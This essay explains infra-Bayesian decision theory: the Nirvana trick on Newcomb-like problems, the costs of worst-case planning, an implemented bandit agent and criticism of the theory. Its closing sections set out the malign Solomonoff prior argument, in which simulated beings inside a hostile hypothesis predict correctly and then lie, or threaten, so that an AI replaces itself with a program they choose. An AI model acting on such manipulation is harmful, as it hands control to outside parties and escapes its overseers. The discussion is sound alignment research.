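Newcomb's problem doesn't require the trick. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* points out that the resulting model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. This shortcut fails when Omega's behaviour on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.

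In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays earns 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 on average, and an agent that refuses earns nothing. On tails the agent takes no relevant action, so an environment that responds only to actions cannot respond differently to the two policies.

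With the Nirvana trick, paying guarantees an expected $4,950. If Murphy picks the copy that predicts refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails but reaches Nirvana by paying on heads. Under the update rule with constants, the agent still pays after the coin lands heads, because the constant for the copy that predicts payment includes the expected $5,000 from the tails branch.

In XOR blackmail, the prediction should make no difference. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. The letter states this condition. An owner who gets the letter and pays therefore has no termites, but paying has no effect on whether there are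 termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99 percent of the time and loses $990 more on average than one who would refuse.

| Problem | Infra-Bayesian choice | Its guarantee | Guarantee of the alternative | Causal choice | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | two-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | refuse | pay |
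| Counterfactual mugging | pay | $4,950 | $0 | refuse | refuse |

The less likely the agent is to reach Nirvana, the larger the reward there has to be. Suppose Nirvana is worth only $10,000, the most that anyone can earn in the mugging. An agent that pays then averages $5,000 if Omega mispredicts it and $4,950 if Omega predicts it correctly, so Murphy still chooses the correct prediction. If the coin landed heads only 1 percent of the time, a correct prediction would be worth $9,899 to an agent that pays, and a wrong one only $100. Murphy would then choose the wrong prediction, and the agent would accept a certain $200 instead of playing.

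Appel's *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020) avoids this by making the reward infinite, so that any chance of Nirvana deters Murphy. This complicates the mathematics. For example, an update has to leave out a-measures that give Nirvana any probability on the excluded branches, because their constants could become infinite.

Updateless decision theory tells an agent to pick the policy with the best expected result at the start and stick to it. Appel proves that the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly this if it has a single environment that depends on its policy, and that it applies maximin if it has a set of them. The proof requires that policy changes in the distant future have little effect on the present. It covers an Omega that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires one-boxing forever, because then a policy change arbitrarily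 far in the future would alter what happens now.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why not combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory, since the usual examples compare infra-Bayesianism only with a Bayesian who follows causal decision theory. On these three problems, the combination would make the same choices as infra-Bayesianism. The reply gave realizability as the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism, which is a separate argument. Gelb adds that the theory is precise enough to run as code in an agent that learns. If the agent's hypotheses include her model of Newcomb's problem, it must learn to one-box to keep its regret low over many rounds.

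That is an advantage, but the demonstrations so far are limited. Appel concedes that working through these problems starting from the right hypothesis is "cheating, in a sense", and that the more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior can learn them. Gelb's model also needs at least one state for every policy. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are already 2^1023 policies.

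### Why policies are deterministic

The trick fails for agents that randomize. Each copy contains a definite prediction, such as one-boxing. An agent that decides by tossing a private coin has an even chance of contradicting whichever prediction Murphy picks. Because a contradiction earns infinite reward, the agent's expected reward is infinite in every copy. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies.

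They also have another reason, mentioned in the discussion of Omega's bets, that doesn't depend on the trick. Any random number generator is part of the environment and may be faulty. For example, a strong magnetic field might bias it, or a very small robot might have room only for a fast but predictable one.

In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will travel to and waits there. Suppose survival is worth 1, dying is worth 0, and the agent can buy a coin for 0.1 to choose the city. Whether the coin is worth buying depends on how well Death can predict the toss. Without the coin, the agent's guaranteed expected payoff is 0. With a fair coin that Death can't read, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the coin picks one city 70 percent of the time and Death knows this, Death waits there and the guarantee falls to 0.2. If Death can read the toss in advance, buying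 the coin guarantees only −0.1, so the agent should keep its money. The three coins correspond to three hypotheses about the environment, and the agent may be uncertain which one holds, but a theory that gave every agent a perfect private coin could describe only the fair coin that Death can't read.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Appel sorts hypotheses by how the agent's policy can affect what happens. (The term "causal law" covers all three kinds, including those that are not causal in this narrower sense.)

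- A hypothesis is causal if a set of ordinary environments can produce it. The policy matters only through the actions the agent takes, though one of the results may be Nirvana.
- A hypothesis is pseudocausal if the policy matters only by ruling out histories that contradict it. Formally, if the hypothesis allows a distribution under one policy, it also allows it under any policy that differs only in situations to which the distribution gives probability zero.
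- An acausal hypothesis can depend on the policy in other ways too.

Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one. Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus are all pseudocausal, so this method works for them. It fails for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, Omega, a predictor that is always right, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing that box full.

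| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Actual reward | Guarantee with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| one-box | two-box | $0 | $0 |
| two-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the third policy, the agent one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty. Murphy can pick the copy in which Omega predicts two-boxing in both situations and so leaves the box empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted, and never sees the full box, where its choice would contradict the prediction. The policy therefore guarantees only $1,000, the same as always two-boxing, so the agent has no reason to prefer it, even though it would actually earn a million.

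The trick can still work against a perfect predictor. In another version, Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent will two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If Murphy mispredicts this agent and leaves the box empty, the agent one-boxes and reaches Nirvana. According to Appel, the trick works when the agent has to accept a worse result in a bad situation to prevent that situation from arising. It fails when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong.

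A small error rate is enough to restore pseudocausality. Suppose that when Omega expects two-boxing on a full box, it still fills the box 1 percent of the time. The mispredicted agent then has some chance of seeing a full box and one-boxing. If the reward in Nirvana is infinite, that chance is enough even in a single round. Gelb's version gives a contradiction only the maximum reward, so the agent needs repeated rounds. In a single round, the third and fourth policies both guarantee $11,000. With her rewards, the third policy's guarantee works out to an average of about $635,000 per round over 100 rounds and $964,000 over 1,000, while always two-boxing stays at $11,000. More generally, Gelb proves that if a problem meets a form of pseudocausality and repeats, and the agent gives enough weight to later rounds, policies that are optimal for the agent's model become optimal for the problem itself.

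For an Omega that never errs, Appel suggests treating the chance of a contradiction as infinitely small but not zero, and having Murphy avoid even that chance. The agent can also use an acausal hypothesis instead of the copies, directly assigning to each policy the result of Omega predicting it correctly. Both methods give the right answer, but neither describes the world as a set of ordinary environments.

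### Where Nirvana comes from

The rule about Nirvana was originally invented to get the right answers. Appel's 2020 post already showed that it was optional, since adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis and then removing it recovers the original hypothesis.

By 2021 Appel had found a way to derive the rule from a belief about complete histories, including the agent's own actions. To find out what a policy leads to, the agent updates on the event that the history is one the policy could produce. An infra-Bayesian update needs a reward for the histories it excludes, which here are those in which the agent acts differently. As with the engineer's warning light, if that reward were 0, the choice would tend to depend on the distributions that made the policy least likely. Using the maximum reward usually prevents this. The Nirvana rule is this assignment of the maximum reward to every history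 that the agent's action contradicts.

The same value comes from treating a wrong prediction as a logical contradiction. A contradiction leaves no possible distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is by convention infinity, or 1 if rewards can't exceed 1. *Proofs Theorems 6-8, Propositions 2, 3* replaces the contradiction with an ordinary state that the agent can never leave, which makes the hypothesis causal. In a later comment on the introduction, Appel wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible".

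The derivation can also lead an agent to choose an action because it was almost sure that it wouldn't. Suppose going right is worth 0.5 and going left 0.4, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's decision and damage the agent, leaving it with a reward of 0. The agent's belief is a single distribution in which it goes left with probability 0.999 and goes right, because of a ray, with probability 0.001. When it updates on going right, the excluded 0.999 of probability counts as maximum reward, so going right is worth 0.999. Going left is worth only 0.4006, so the agent goes right. The same calculation could recommend a disastrous action that the agent was sure it would never take.

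Appel solves this by leaving the agent's own choice open. The credal set then contains two distributions, one in which the agent almost certainly goes left and one in which it almost certainly goes right, each with a 0.001 chance that a cosmic ray flips the decision. Going right is now worth 0.5005 and going left 0.4006, so the agent goes right because of what it expects to find there. If the agent believes that going right always brings a cosmic ray, going right is worth 0 and going left 0.4, so it goes left. The update evaluates an action sensibly only if at least one distribution in the set makes that action likely.

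## What does planning for the worst case gain, and what does it cost?

A reader of Appel and Kosoy's introduction objected that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from the average case. For example, in the worst case, someone deciding how to spend the afternoon has a stroke within seconds and dies, but nobody chooses plans by how well they would do in that event. People have made versions of this complaint, that infra-Bayesianism is paranoid, ever since.

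### Strokes and meteors

The reply under the post was that the agent takes the worst case only within each law and then averages over laws. A law might cap the probability of a stroke this afternoon at one in a million. Murphy has to respect that limit, so an agent that has learned the law can carry out its plans. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory with Kosoy, similarly stresses in *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* that some law constrains Murphy and that the agent has to discover which. On this view, the agent assumes the worst only about things it could never find out.

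Another reader imagined playing a bandit game in a room where a meteor might come through the ceiling, and wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor. Suppose the agent gives 95 percent of its prior to a law about the game and 5 percent to a law under which anything can happen. Every action has the same guarantee under the second law, so that law doesn't affect the agent's choice, just as the hopeless law didn't in the bit-guessing example. The same would be true if the meteor instead brought everyone eternal bliss.

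The reader answered that a meteor does not make all actions equally good, since people would still have time to say goodbye. An example with invented rewards shows how much this matters.

| Action | Reward if no meteor comes | Reward if a meteor comes |
|---|---|---|
| play the game | 0.7 | 0 |
| say goodbye | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If each column is a separate law, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, playing is worth 0.665 and saying goodbye 0.105. Saying goodbye would be the better choice only if the meteor had a weight above 0.75. A small precaution can still be worthwhile. If phoning one's parents before the game loses 0.005 when no meteor comes and gains 0.2 when one does, the agent should make the call.

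The defence fails if both columns belong to a single credal set that puts no limit on the meteor's probability. Playing then guarantees 0 and saying goodbye guarantees 0.1, so the agent says goodbye. The reply in the comments conceded this. The remedy is to limit the meteor's probability in every distribution in the set. With a limit of 5 percent, playing guarantees 0.665 again. The agent would say goodbye only if the set allowed probabilities above about 86 percent.

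The reader who brought up the stroke also argued that if the truth may lie outside the agent's hypotheses, the agent knows the real worst case no better than it knows the real average. The reply was that a Bayesian with limited computing power who favours simple hypotheses has to assume that the world is both simple and easy to compute, which is false of a world that contains the agent. Its infra-Bayesian counterpart has to assume only that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit. This assumption is the weaker form of realizability mentioned earlier, so the reader was right that the problem doesn't go away entirely.

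Some people have milder intuitions about the unknown than either side. One commenter on Matolcsi's introduction described treating whatever they don't understand as noise, which gives worse results than full understanding would but brings some good luck as well as bad. In infra-Bayesian terms, this person expects Murphy to be bound by undiscovered laws, but an agent can act on that expectation only if it can state such a law.

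### When things go better than expected

Worst-case planning has a less obvious drawback, which appears when the agent is lucky. In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it knows no other laws. On a rainy day when it has just stubbed its toe, the world looks the way Murphy would arrange it, and the agent leaves the stove alone. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. These pleasures outweigh the pain of a burn, so Murphy would not have provided them just to trick the agent into touching the stove. Because such luck never comes in the worst case, a policy of touching the stove after it has the same guarantee as a policy of never touching the stove.

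Kosoy gave a simpler version, stated here in rewards. On every turn the agent sees a good sign, worth 1, or a bad sign, worth 0. It also chooses between action *a*, which has no penalty, and action *b*, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. It knows nothing about what controls the signs. Always choosing *a* guarantees only 0, because Murphy can show bad signs forever. Choosing *b* after each good sign and *a* otherwise also guarantees 0, because Murphy would have to give the agent 1 to make it lose 0.1. Maximin therefore ranks the two policies equally. But if good signs in fact appear every turn for reasons unrelated to the agent, the second policy loses 0.1 on almost every turn.

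Kosoy accepted that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but she thought a natural learning algorithm would behave better. Such an algorithm picks a law that still looks plausible and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if the best policy for some plausible law included doing so. She also questioned whether an agent can ever be sure that touching the stove is bad overall. With a rich enough prior, there is always some law under which touching it has a hidden benefit, just as action *b* might cause the good signs, so the agent has to keep exploring. Matolcsi agreed that every agent must explore, but still found it strange that a change in the weather could make an agent lose its guarantee about a stove it had already tested many times. Kosoy sketched stricter conditions that might exclude the behaviour, but was unsure whether an agent could satisfy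 them.

One might try to repair the problem with laws that say the stove burns and the rest of life brings at least some average reward. Matolcsi found that the difficulty with this depends on the period over which the law takes the average. If the period is fixed, such as 100 turns, an environment whose good and bad stretches keep getting longer will eventually violate every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to refer to how long that life is, and such laws can be impossible to test without losing too much reward. For example, a law might say that the stove burns the agent for half of its life and afterwards turns things to gold, which the agent can test only by getting burned for half its life.

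Richer laws help, as they did with the square-free numbers. If the agent has a law that explains most of its good luck, the rest is small enough for Murphy to have used as bait, so the agent has a reason to avoid the stove. But it then needs laws about the weather and lost coins to behave sensibly around stoves, and the theory's original appeal was that an agent could know one regularity without assuming anything about the rest of the world.

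### The first implemented agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. The designer builds the agent's beliefs by combining single a-measures in two ways. A weighted average represents ordinary uncertainty, and a union without weights represents Knightian uncertainty. The two can be nested, so the designer decides which of the agent's uncertainties are assigned probabilities.

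One experiment uses two arms whose chances of paying out change every round in a way the agent knows nothing about. Arm 1's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent picks arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. The classical agents in the comparison are each certain of one extreme combination. An agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 picks arm 1. If the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, the worst case for this agent, it averages 0.5 less per round than the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent never averages more than 0.3 less.

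As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick arm 2, since it would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2. The experiment shows that a prior can mislead an agent, but not that worst-case planning beats a sensible prior. Raising the upper limit of arm 1 to 0.95 would make the two agents choose differently. The uniform Bayesian would then expect 0.625 from arm 1 and switch to it, while the infra-Bayesian would stay with arm 2. By the Bayesian's estimate, the infra-Bayesian would earn 0.025 less per round, but it would be guaranteed 0.4 instead of 0.3.

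No agent learns anything in this experiment. Even if arm 1 paid more for a thousand rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent would not switch to it. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive before cutting its payments. But the agent never switches only because it has a single law, which allows the payments to be cut at any time. If it also gave some weight to a law under which arm 1 always has at least a 0.6 chance of paying, it could learn to rely on that law.

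### The trap bandit

In a further experiment, the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the reward. All the agents assign ordinary probabilities to which arm is which. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without probabilities. Regret is measured against an agent that knows the true world.

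| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always take the arm with the higher expected reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. This barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

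These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of a trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Such a pull loses 10 on average from the risk of catastrophe and earns 0.4 more than the other arm, for a net loss of 9.6. In its median run in the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulls the trapped arm once. The Bayesian agent that expects safety typically pulls it more than sixty times, and apparently stops only after the catastrophe. In a safe world, choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It avoids the better arm because that arm might be trapped, so it never learns that there is no trap.

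The Bayesian agent gets its poor result of 609.6 only because it starts out nearly certain that the world is safe, when nearly all the worlds are risky. If the world is risky with probability α, the better-paying arm is worth 0.4 − 10α more per pull than the other one, so a greedy Bayesian avoids it whenever α is above 4 percent. An agent that initially considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would have been as cautious from the first round as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have lost about as much in the safe worlds.

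In the mostly safe worlds, the median and the 95th percentile both leave out the 1.5 percent of runs in which the Bayesian suffers a catastrophe. Its regret in a risky world averages about 600, but such worlds come up only once in a hundred runs, so they add about 6 to its average regret. That is still far below 39.6. A designer who knows that most worlds are safe would therefore prefer the Bayesian agent, even though the infra-Bayesian agent arguably does nothing wrong by its own standard, since its law always allows the trap and the worse arm has the better guarantee.

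The paper's title claims that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning "for worst-case robustness". The data support this when the classical agent's prior is badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent tied with a Bayesian whose prior was right and did much worse when the danger was rare. Aryal and colleagues did not compare it with other methods that plan for the worst case, such as those for robust Markov decision processes, so the experiments cannot show what infra-Bayesianism adds to those methods. They also note that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in the experiment was that it avoided the danger without anyone having to supply a probability for it.

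### Newcomb's problem without learning

The same program also plays Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found the best policies, some of which require the agent to randomize, in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

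In this test the agent knows every reward and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues say. There is also no Knightian uncertainty, so the maximin rule makes no difference. Any program that compared whole policies using the same payoffs would get the same answers.

Kosoy has argued for a harder test, which would compare infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary reinforcement learners. She considers causal and evidential decision theory too simple to be serious rivals because both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find out. An ordinary learner learns to one-box if the original problem repeats, but it can fail to reach the best reward in other repeated games of this type. According to Kosoy, an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in all the pseudocausal ones. By her standard, Aryal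 and colleagues have confirmed that their program calculates correctly but have yet to run the more interesting experiment, the comparison with reinforcement learners.

### How much has the theory proved?

In 2023, towards the end of a research fellowship, Matolcsi wrote a largely critical review of infra-Bayesianism after spending three months reading and thinking about it. He found mostly definitions and conjectures, and very few useful properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. The early posts had led him to expect that so much mathematics would have solved a large part of the problems they began with. He still thought the output was impressive for a theory that only two people had worked on for a few years.

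He went through AIXI's known weaknesses one at a time. Infra-Bayesianism did not address its uncomputable prior or its enormous need for data, and it had no account of traps, which he considered the most serious problem. On non-realizability he saw a real improvement but could not tell how large it was. Results about games between infra-Bayesian agents were still preliminary. The theory did best on Newcomb-like problems. (His gravest objection, to a rule called the monotonicity principle, belongs with the discussion of hostile hypotheses.)

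In a later exchange with Kosoy, Matolcsi distinguished internal results, which are about a theory's own objects, from external results, which help with problems people already cared about. Complex analysis has many beautiful theorems about its own functions, but it became important to other mathematicians because it helped them calculate integrals and prove the prime number theorem. Matolcsi counted the work on learning Newcomb's problem as external and the theorems about infra-Bayesian bandits as internal. He worried that newcomers overestimated the number of external results. A group of young researchers had even asked him whether infra-Bayesianism could already combine competing scientific theories into a single model.

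Kosoy partly agreed, but found the boundary blurry. She wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and expects infra-Bayesianism to be part of it, so she thinks a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents already bears on the original question. The bandit results may be necessary steps towards stronger ones. She could imagine regret bounds so powerful that any algorithm satisfying them would be close to artificial general intelligence, and nobody would call those bounds internal. She was also comfortable with a research programme that produced only internal results for a long time.

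Several of the learning results appeared after this exchange and answer part of the criticism. Most of them still bound regret against a law, which is a quantity the theory itself defines. But Appel and Kosoy's bound for repeated robust Markov decision processes addresses a problem that operations researchers had posed independently, and it improves on an earlier bound once there are enough episodes. That makes it an external result in Matolcsi's sense, though it is a technical one and far from an agent that can cope with an open-ended world.

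Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help much in understanding real ones. He illustrated the case for such a theory with chess. Nobody can predict a strong player's moves by examining the neurons in a brain or an artificial network, but one can prove that perfect play never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, and expect strong players to be close enough to perfect to avoid it too. He thought this argument did not extend to general intelligence. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind in response to evidence, but understanding better how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning differ would not have helped the British generals to anticipate him. Matolcsi expected the first very powerful AI systems to be bundles of heuristics, as Napoleon was. He reports Kosoy's guess that studying the ideal will still give useful insights into systems that only approximate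 it. Neither had strong evidence, and by Matolcsi's account Kosoy agreed that it was too early to say whether infra-Bayesianism would prove especially fruitful.

### Who chooses the sets?

Someone asked Matolcsi whether an agent that rarely meets an adversary would do better with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. He answered that Kosoy would say this option doesn't exist, since no agent can have hypotheses that describe the whole world. Matolcsi himself thought fully infra-Bayesian reasoning was probably unachievable too, because the laws would have to be impossibly detailed for the agent to do well. He also agreed that the theory was more paranoid than necessary.

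How cautious the agent is depends on its credal sets, which the theory leaves the designer to choose. In the trap bandit, Aryal and colleagues let the probability of a risky world be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose they had instead limited it to the range from 0 to *u*. Once the agent had a good idea of which arm gave higher rewards, its choice would depend only on whether *u* was above 4 percent, because the worst case for that arm is always that the probability of danger is *u*. The agent would take the arm if the limit were 2 percent, as the Bayesian that expected safety did, and avoid it if the limit were 10 percent. The designer no longer has to choose an exact probability, but still has to decide whether the limit should be above 4 percent.

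If the set is too wide, the guarantee is still true but may be too weak to be useful, as it was for the agent that took the worse arm 99 times, whereas if the set is too narrow, the guarantee may be false. An agent that isn't sure how wide the set should be can hold several laws, some with tight limits and some with loose ones, and learn which tight ones it can trust. This works if testing a tight law loses little reward. In the trap bandit, the only way to test "this world is safe" is to keep pulling the arm that may be trapped. How soon the agent runs this test depends on the law's prior weight, so the designer still has to choose a probability.

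The world being too complex for an agent to model isn't enough to justify imprecise credences, because that argument would apply almost everywhere. In a 2025 online debate about imprecise credences, one participant pointed out that practically every environment is more complex than the people in it. Another, who had written the post under discussion, replied that this is why complexity alone can't determine when credences should be imprecise. For instance, a coin toss takes place in a world too complex for anyone to model, yet a probability of one half usually works well enough.

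The other participant suggested using imprecise credences only when the imprecision matters enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a more complicated model, and added that someone who has to choose between two options needs a best guess. The author replied that a guess made under pressure need not be what the person believes, and asked how anyone could measure those drawbacks without taking sides. The common claim that precise probabilities lead to better decisions is circular if "better" means a higher expected reward according to some precise probabilities.

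Maximin lets an agent choose without a best guess, but the dispute over standards applies to it too. In the trap bandit, the Bayesian agent that expects safety easily wins on average regret when 1 percent of worlds are risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent wins by about 600 when the agents are scored in a risky world. Preferring one score over the other requires having already decided whether to assign danger a probability or treat it as too serious to average over.

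## What if some of the hypotheses are themselves hostile?

Aryal and colleagues wrote their agent's hypotheses by hand, so none of the hypotheses included beings with their own plans. An agent in an open-ended world would need a much broader prior. The best-known candidate gives some weight to every computer program, and some of those programs may simulate intelligent beings who realize that an agent elsewhere is using their universe to make forecasts.

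### How a short program could mislead

The Solomonoff prior gives a program of *n* bits a weight proportional to 2^−*n*. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. To forecast the next bit after 0101, an agent compares the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so a program that simulates a whole universe can outweigh one that simulates a single town, if the universe's starting conditions take fewer bits to write down.

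Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior is "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) works out his argument in detail. Suppose an AI uses the prior to predict what a person will type. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and picks out the keystrokes. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, where intelligent beings have evolved. These beings could work out that short programs simulate their universe and read an output from some easily described place in it. They could then simulate our world to predict the typing, and write correct predictions in that place. The program that contains them would become one of the AI's successful hypotheses. When an important decision came up, they could write a false prediction that led the AI to do what they wanted.

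Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later starts to lie need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws of a universe, its starting state and a rule for reading the output. Beings inside that universe decide when to lie, so the program needs no extra bits to specify the lie.

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to illustrate how short such a program could be. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules in a favourable programming language, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for reading the output, and estimates that a universe with intelligent beings would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes in total. He guesses that the observations identifying an important decision based on the prior contain at least a million bytes. Any program that accounts for them must therefore be long, and a simple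 universe would take up only a tiny part of it. These figures are very rough, since nobody knows whether such a small starting pattern can lead to intelligent life.

The beings can also choose which universes to predict. If only one universe in a million uses a version of the prior that favours them, they can ignore the rest and put a million times as much effort into predicting the ones where they can gain influence.

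### Bridge rules

In a comment on Xu's post, Kosoy blames the combination of a preference for simple hypotheses with what she calls a Cartesian view, in which an agent describes the world only through its own actions and observations. Even if the laws of physics are short, a Cartesian hypothesis also needs bridge rules to translate particles and fields into the pixels of the AI's camera, and these rules are very complex.

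She gave an example on AXRP of the odd beliefs this can produce even without an attacker. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI considers the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and then a fundamental constant changes. This exception takes only a few extra bits to describe in terms of pixels, but it would be absurdly complicated to describe in terms of physics, because the laws of nature would have to single out one camera.

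Attackers can exploit the same weakness by writing their predictions somewhere that is easy to describe using their own physics, such as in the spins of certain electrons. If this makes their hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight. As long as both hypotheses predict the same observations, Bayes' rule leaves that ratio unchanged, and the AI is practically certain that it is in a simulation.

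The attackers then have to lie only once. In Kosoy's example, they predict that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a program they have chosen, and something terrible if it refuses. The AI replaces itself, and the next observations refute the hypothesis, but the old AI is no longer there to learn from them. A threat may never be refuted, because an AI that always obeys never finds out what would have happened if it had refused.

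### Doubts about the argument

John Wentworth objected under Xu's post that hostile programs in the prior are not enough for an attack. The Solomonoff prior is guaranteed to predict well despite them, given enough data, if the true environment is among its hypotheses. The attack therefore matters only where this guarantee fails, such as when the agent is part of the world it is predicting. He expected a good theory of such agents to remove the problem, and mentioned infra-Bayesianism as a possible example, though he had not studied it closely. Christiano replied that the attackers can be honest whenever the AI gets feedback and lie only on important decisions where it gets none. He could not see how a better theory of such agents would prevent this.

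Christiano nevertheless thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in practice, because an AI that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself could have used that computing power to be smarter. Kosoy disagreed, because the AI does not have to run the simulation. It can reason about who might be simulating it and what they would want, just as people can. She also asked what an AI should do if it found real evidence of simulators, such as a physical constant with exactly the value that simulators would be likely to choose. It would then be rational for the AI to take them into account. Relatedly, Matolcsi says in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument depends little on the details of the Solomonoff prior.

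The beings might also be unable to carry out the attack, because they do not know which place in their universe the program reads. One critic argued that their guesses about this can be no better than the prior, so they would gain no advantage over programs that read the right place by chance. Christiano answered that only a tiny fraction of the programs containing them have to produce good predictions, as long as that fraction is larger than the fraction of programs that happen to output the pixels of a particular camera.

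The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the beings must also understand the AI's prior well enough to manipulate it, using less computing power than the AI would need to use that prior. A reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* called such gaps in computing power very common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That makes the attack conceivable, but does not show that an efficient enough algorithm exists for this problem.

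People still disagree about this argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take it more seriously because the Solomonoff prior doesn't account for the fact that anything using it must be running on a computer, though he still had many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's post expected the argument to fail when formalized, and noted that no real machine can compute the Solomonoff prior. Whether the argument applies to approximations that a machine could compute is a separate question.

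### Why Murphy does not help

An infra-Bayesian agent is vulnerable to the same attack. Kosoy has suggested building a simplicity prior over laws like the Solomonoff prior, but from programs that can consult an outside source of answers. Murphy controls the answers, which represent Knightian uncertainty. Murphy has nothing to choose when a program never consults the source, so every hostile program in the Solomonoff prior has a counterpart in this prior. Since the agent still averages across laws, a hostile law with a large weight can control its decisions.

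Taking the minimum across hypotheses as well makes things worse, though it may seem safer. The following example uses invented numbers, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Reward for action A | Reward for action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| hostile | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.99 | 0.505 |
| Minimum | | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the benign hypothesis is true and the attackers want the agent to choose B. An agent that averages over the hypotheses chooses A unless the hostile hypothesis has a weight above one third. An agent that takes the minimum across both hypotheses chooses B, even if the hostile hypothesis has a weight of 10^−30. Minimizing the largest regret also leads to B, since A has a regret of 1 if the hostile hypothesis is true and B has a regret of only 0.5 if the benign one is.

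With rewards between 0 and 1, a hypothesis of weight *w* can raise an action's average value by at most *w*, so an unlikely threat has little influence. Taking the minimum sets no such limit, and anyone who can get a threatening hypothesis into the prior can influence the agent. But averaging protects the agent only while the hostile hypothesis has a small weight, and Kosoy's argument about bridge rules suggests that its weight could be close to 1. The agent would then choose B under either method, so a remedy has to reduce the weight itself.

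### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

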